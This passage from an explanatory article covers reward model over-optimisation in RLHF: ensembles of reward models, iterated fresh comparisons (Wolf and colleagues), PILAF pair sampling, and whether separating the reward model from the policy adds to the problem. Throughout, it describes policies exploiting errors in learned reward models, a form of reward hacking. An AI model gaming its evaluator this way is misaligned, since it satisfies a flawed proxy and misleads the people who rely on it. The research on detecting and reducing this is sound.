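Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three models score Y at 5, 1 and 0, and all score X at 1. Averaging gives Y a score of 2, which cuts its probability from 97% to 7% with beta at 0.5. Taking the lowest score cuts the probability to 0.1%. Neither method helps if all three models have the same error, which is likely when they share training data and a pretrained model. Taking the lowest score can also penalise a good but unusual response that only one model scores too low.

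Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that averaging reward models from successive rounds of training was not significantly better than using the latest one. Averaging and taking the lowest score both worked much better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much ensembles help large reward models.

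### Fresh comparisons

Asking people about the trained policy's own responses addresses the problem more directly. Only 2% of pairs from the reference policy contain both X and Y, compared with 46% from the policy trained with beta at 1. People would quickly reveal the mistake, and the next reward model could correct it. Waiting too long makes this harder, because with beta at 0.5 nearly every response is Y and only 6% of pairs contain both.

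Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this process. In each round, the current policy wrote new responses, a larger reward model judged them in place of people, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even when the policy moved far from that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

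The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from every round and restarting each policy from the original model. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. The policies had only 410 million parameters, and the simulated judge's standards were fixed, so larger models and real labellers may behave differently.

This remedy keeps the reward model separate, and Christiano and colleagues had already used it in 2017.

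### Choosing pairs to suit the policy

In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) try to remove a mismatch between the two stages that remains even with fresh responses. The reward model's training loss depends on predicted choices, while the policy depends on the rewards themselves. Suppose the reward model overstates two reward gaps by 2 points each. If the true gap is 0, the predicted preference changes from 50% to 88%, a large error that training will correct. If the true gap is 5, the prediction changes only from 99.3% to 99.9%, which barely affects the loss. Yet both mistakes multiply the policy's odds of giving the higher-reward response rather than the other by the same factor, exp(2 / beta).

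PILAF compensates by changing which pairs people judge. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy. Otherwise, one comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. People then compare responses with very different implicit rewards more often, which offsets the weak effect of these pairs on the loss. With beta at 1, this would raise the share of pairs containing both X and Y from 46% to 71%.

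Feng and colleagues prove that, with an idealised version of this sampling, fitting the comparisons moves the policy in almost the same direction as maximising the true reward minus the KL penalty. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

They tested PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, using a reward model in place of human labellers. The table compares it with drawing both responses from the current policy:

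| Training | Sampling | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons after each pass through the prompts | Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.2 |
| New comparisons after each pass through the prompts | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 |
| New comparisons at every step | Ordinary | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| New comparisons at every step | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF's main advantage was that it achieved a similar reward while staying closer to the reference policy. When new comparisons were collected after each training pass, it also matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Generating the responses took about one and a half times as much computation, but each pair needed no extra labelling. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the final policies, so the experiment tests how efficiently a policy learns from a reward model, not what happens when that model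 is wrong.

### How much of the problem comes from the split

Most over-optimisation comes from optimising any learned substitute for human judgement. DPO over-optimises without a separate reward model, best-of-n does so without training a policy, and the policies in *Rubric Dropout* did so without a reward fitted to comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), similarly attributes the problem to using an imperfect, simplified evaluator, whatever the source of its scores.

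The split adds a risk of its own, because reinforcement learning tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Gans (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, using an economic model in which RLHF helps when the learned reward matches true quality and can amplify the error when it doesn't. But merging the two stages doesn't remove this risk, because a policy trained directly on a fixed dataset also has to generalise to responses that nobody compared.

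The most effective remedies work with or without the split. Fresh comparisons reduced over-optimisation in the two-stage experiments of Wolf and colleagues, and PILAF made better use of them in DPO. With a separate reward model, developers can also test it, combine it with others and retrain it before it changes the policy. It is harder to estimate how much the split itself contributes to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured only optimisation against separate reward models, and Rafailov and colleagues measured only direct methods, so their curves can't show which approach over-optimises more when both learn from the same comparisons.
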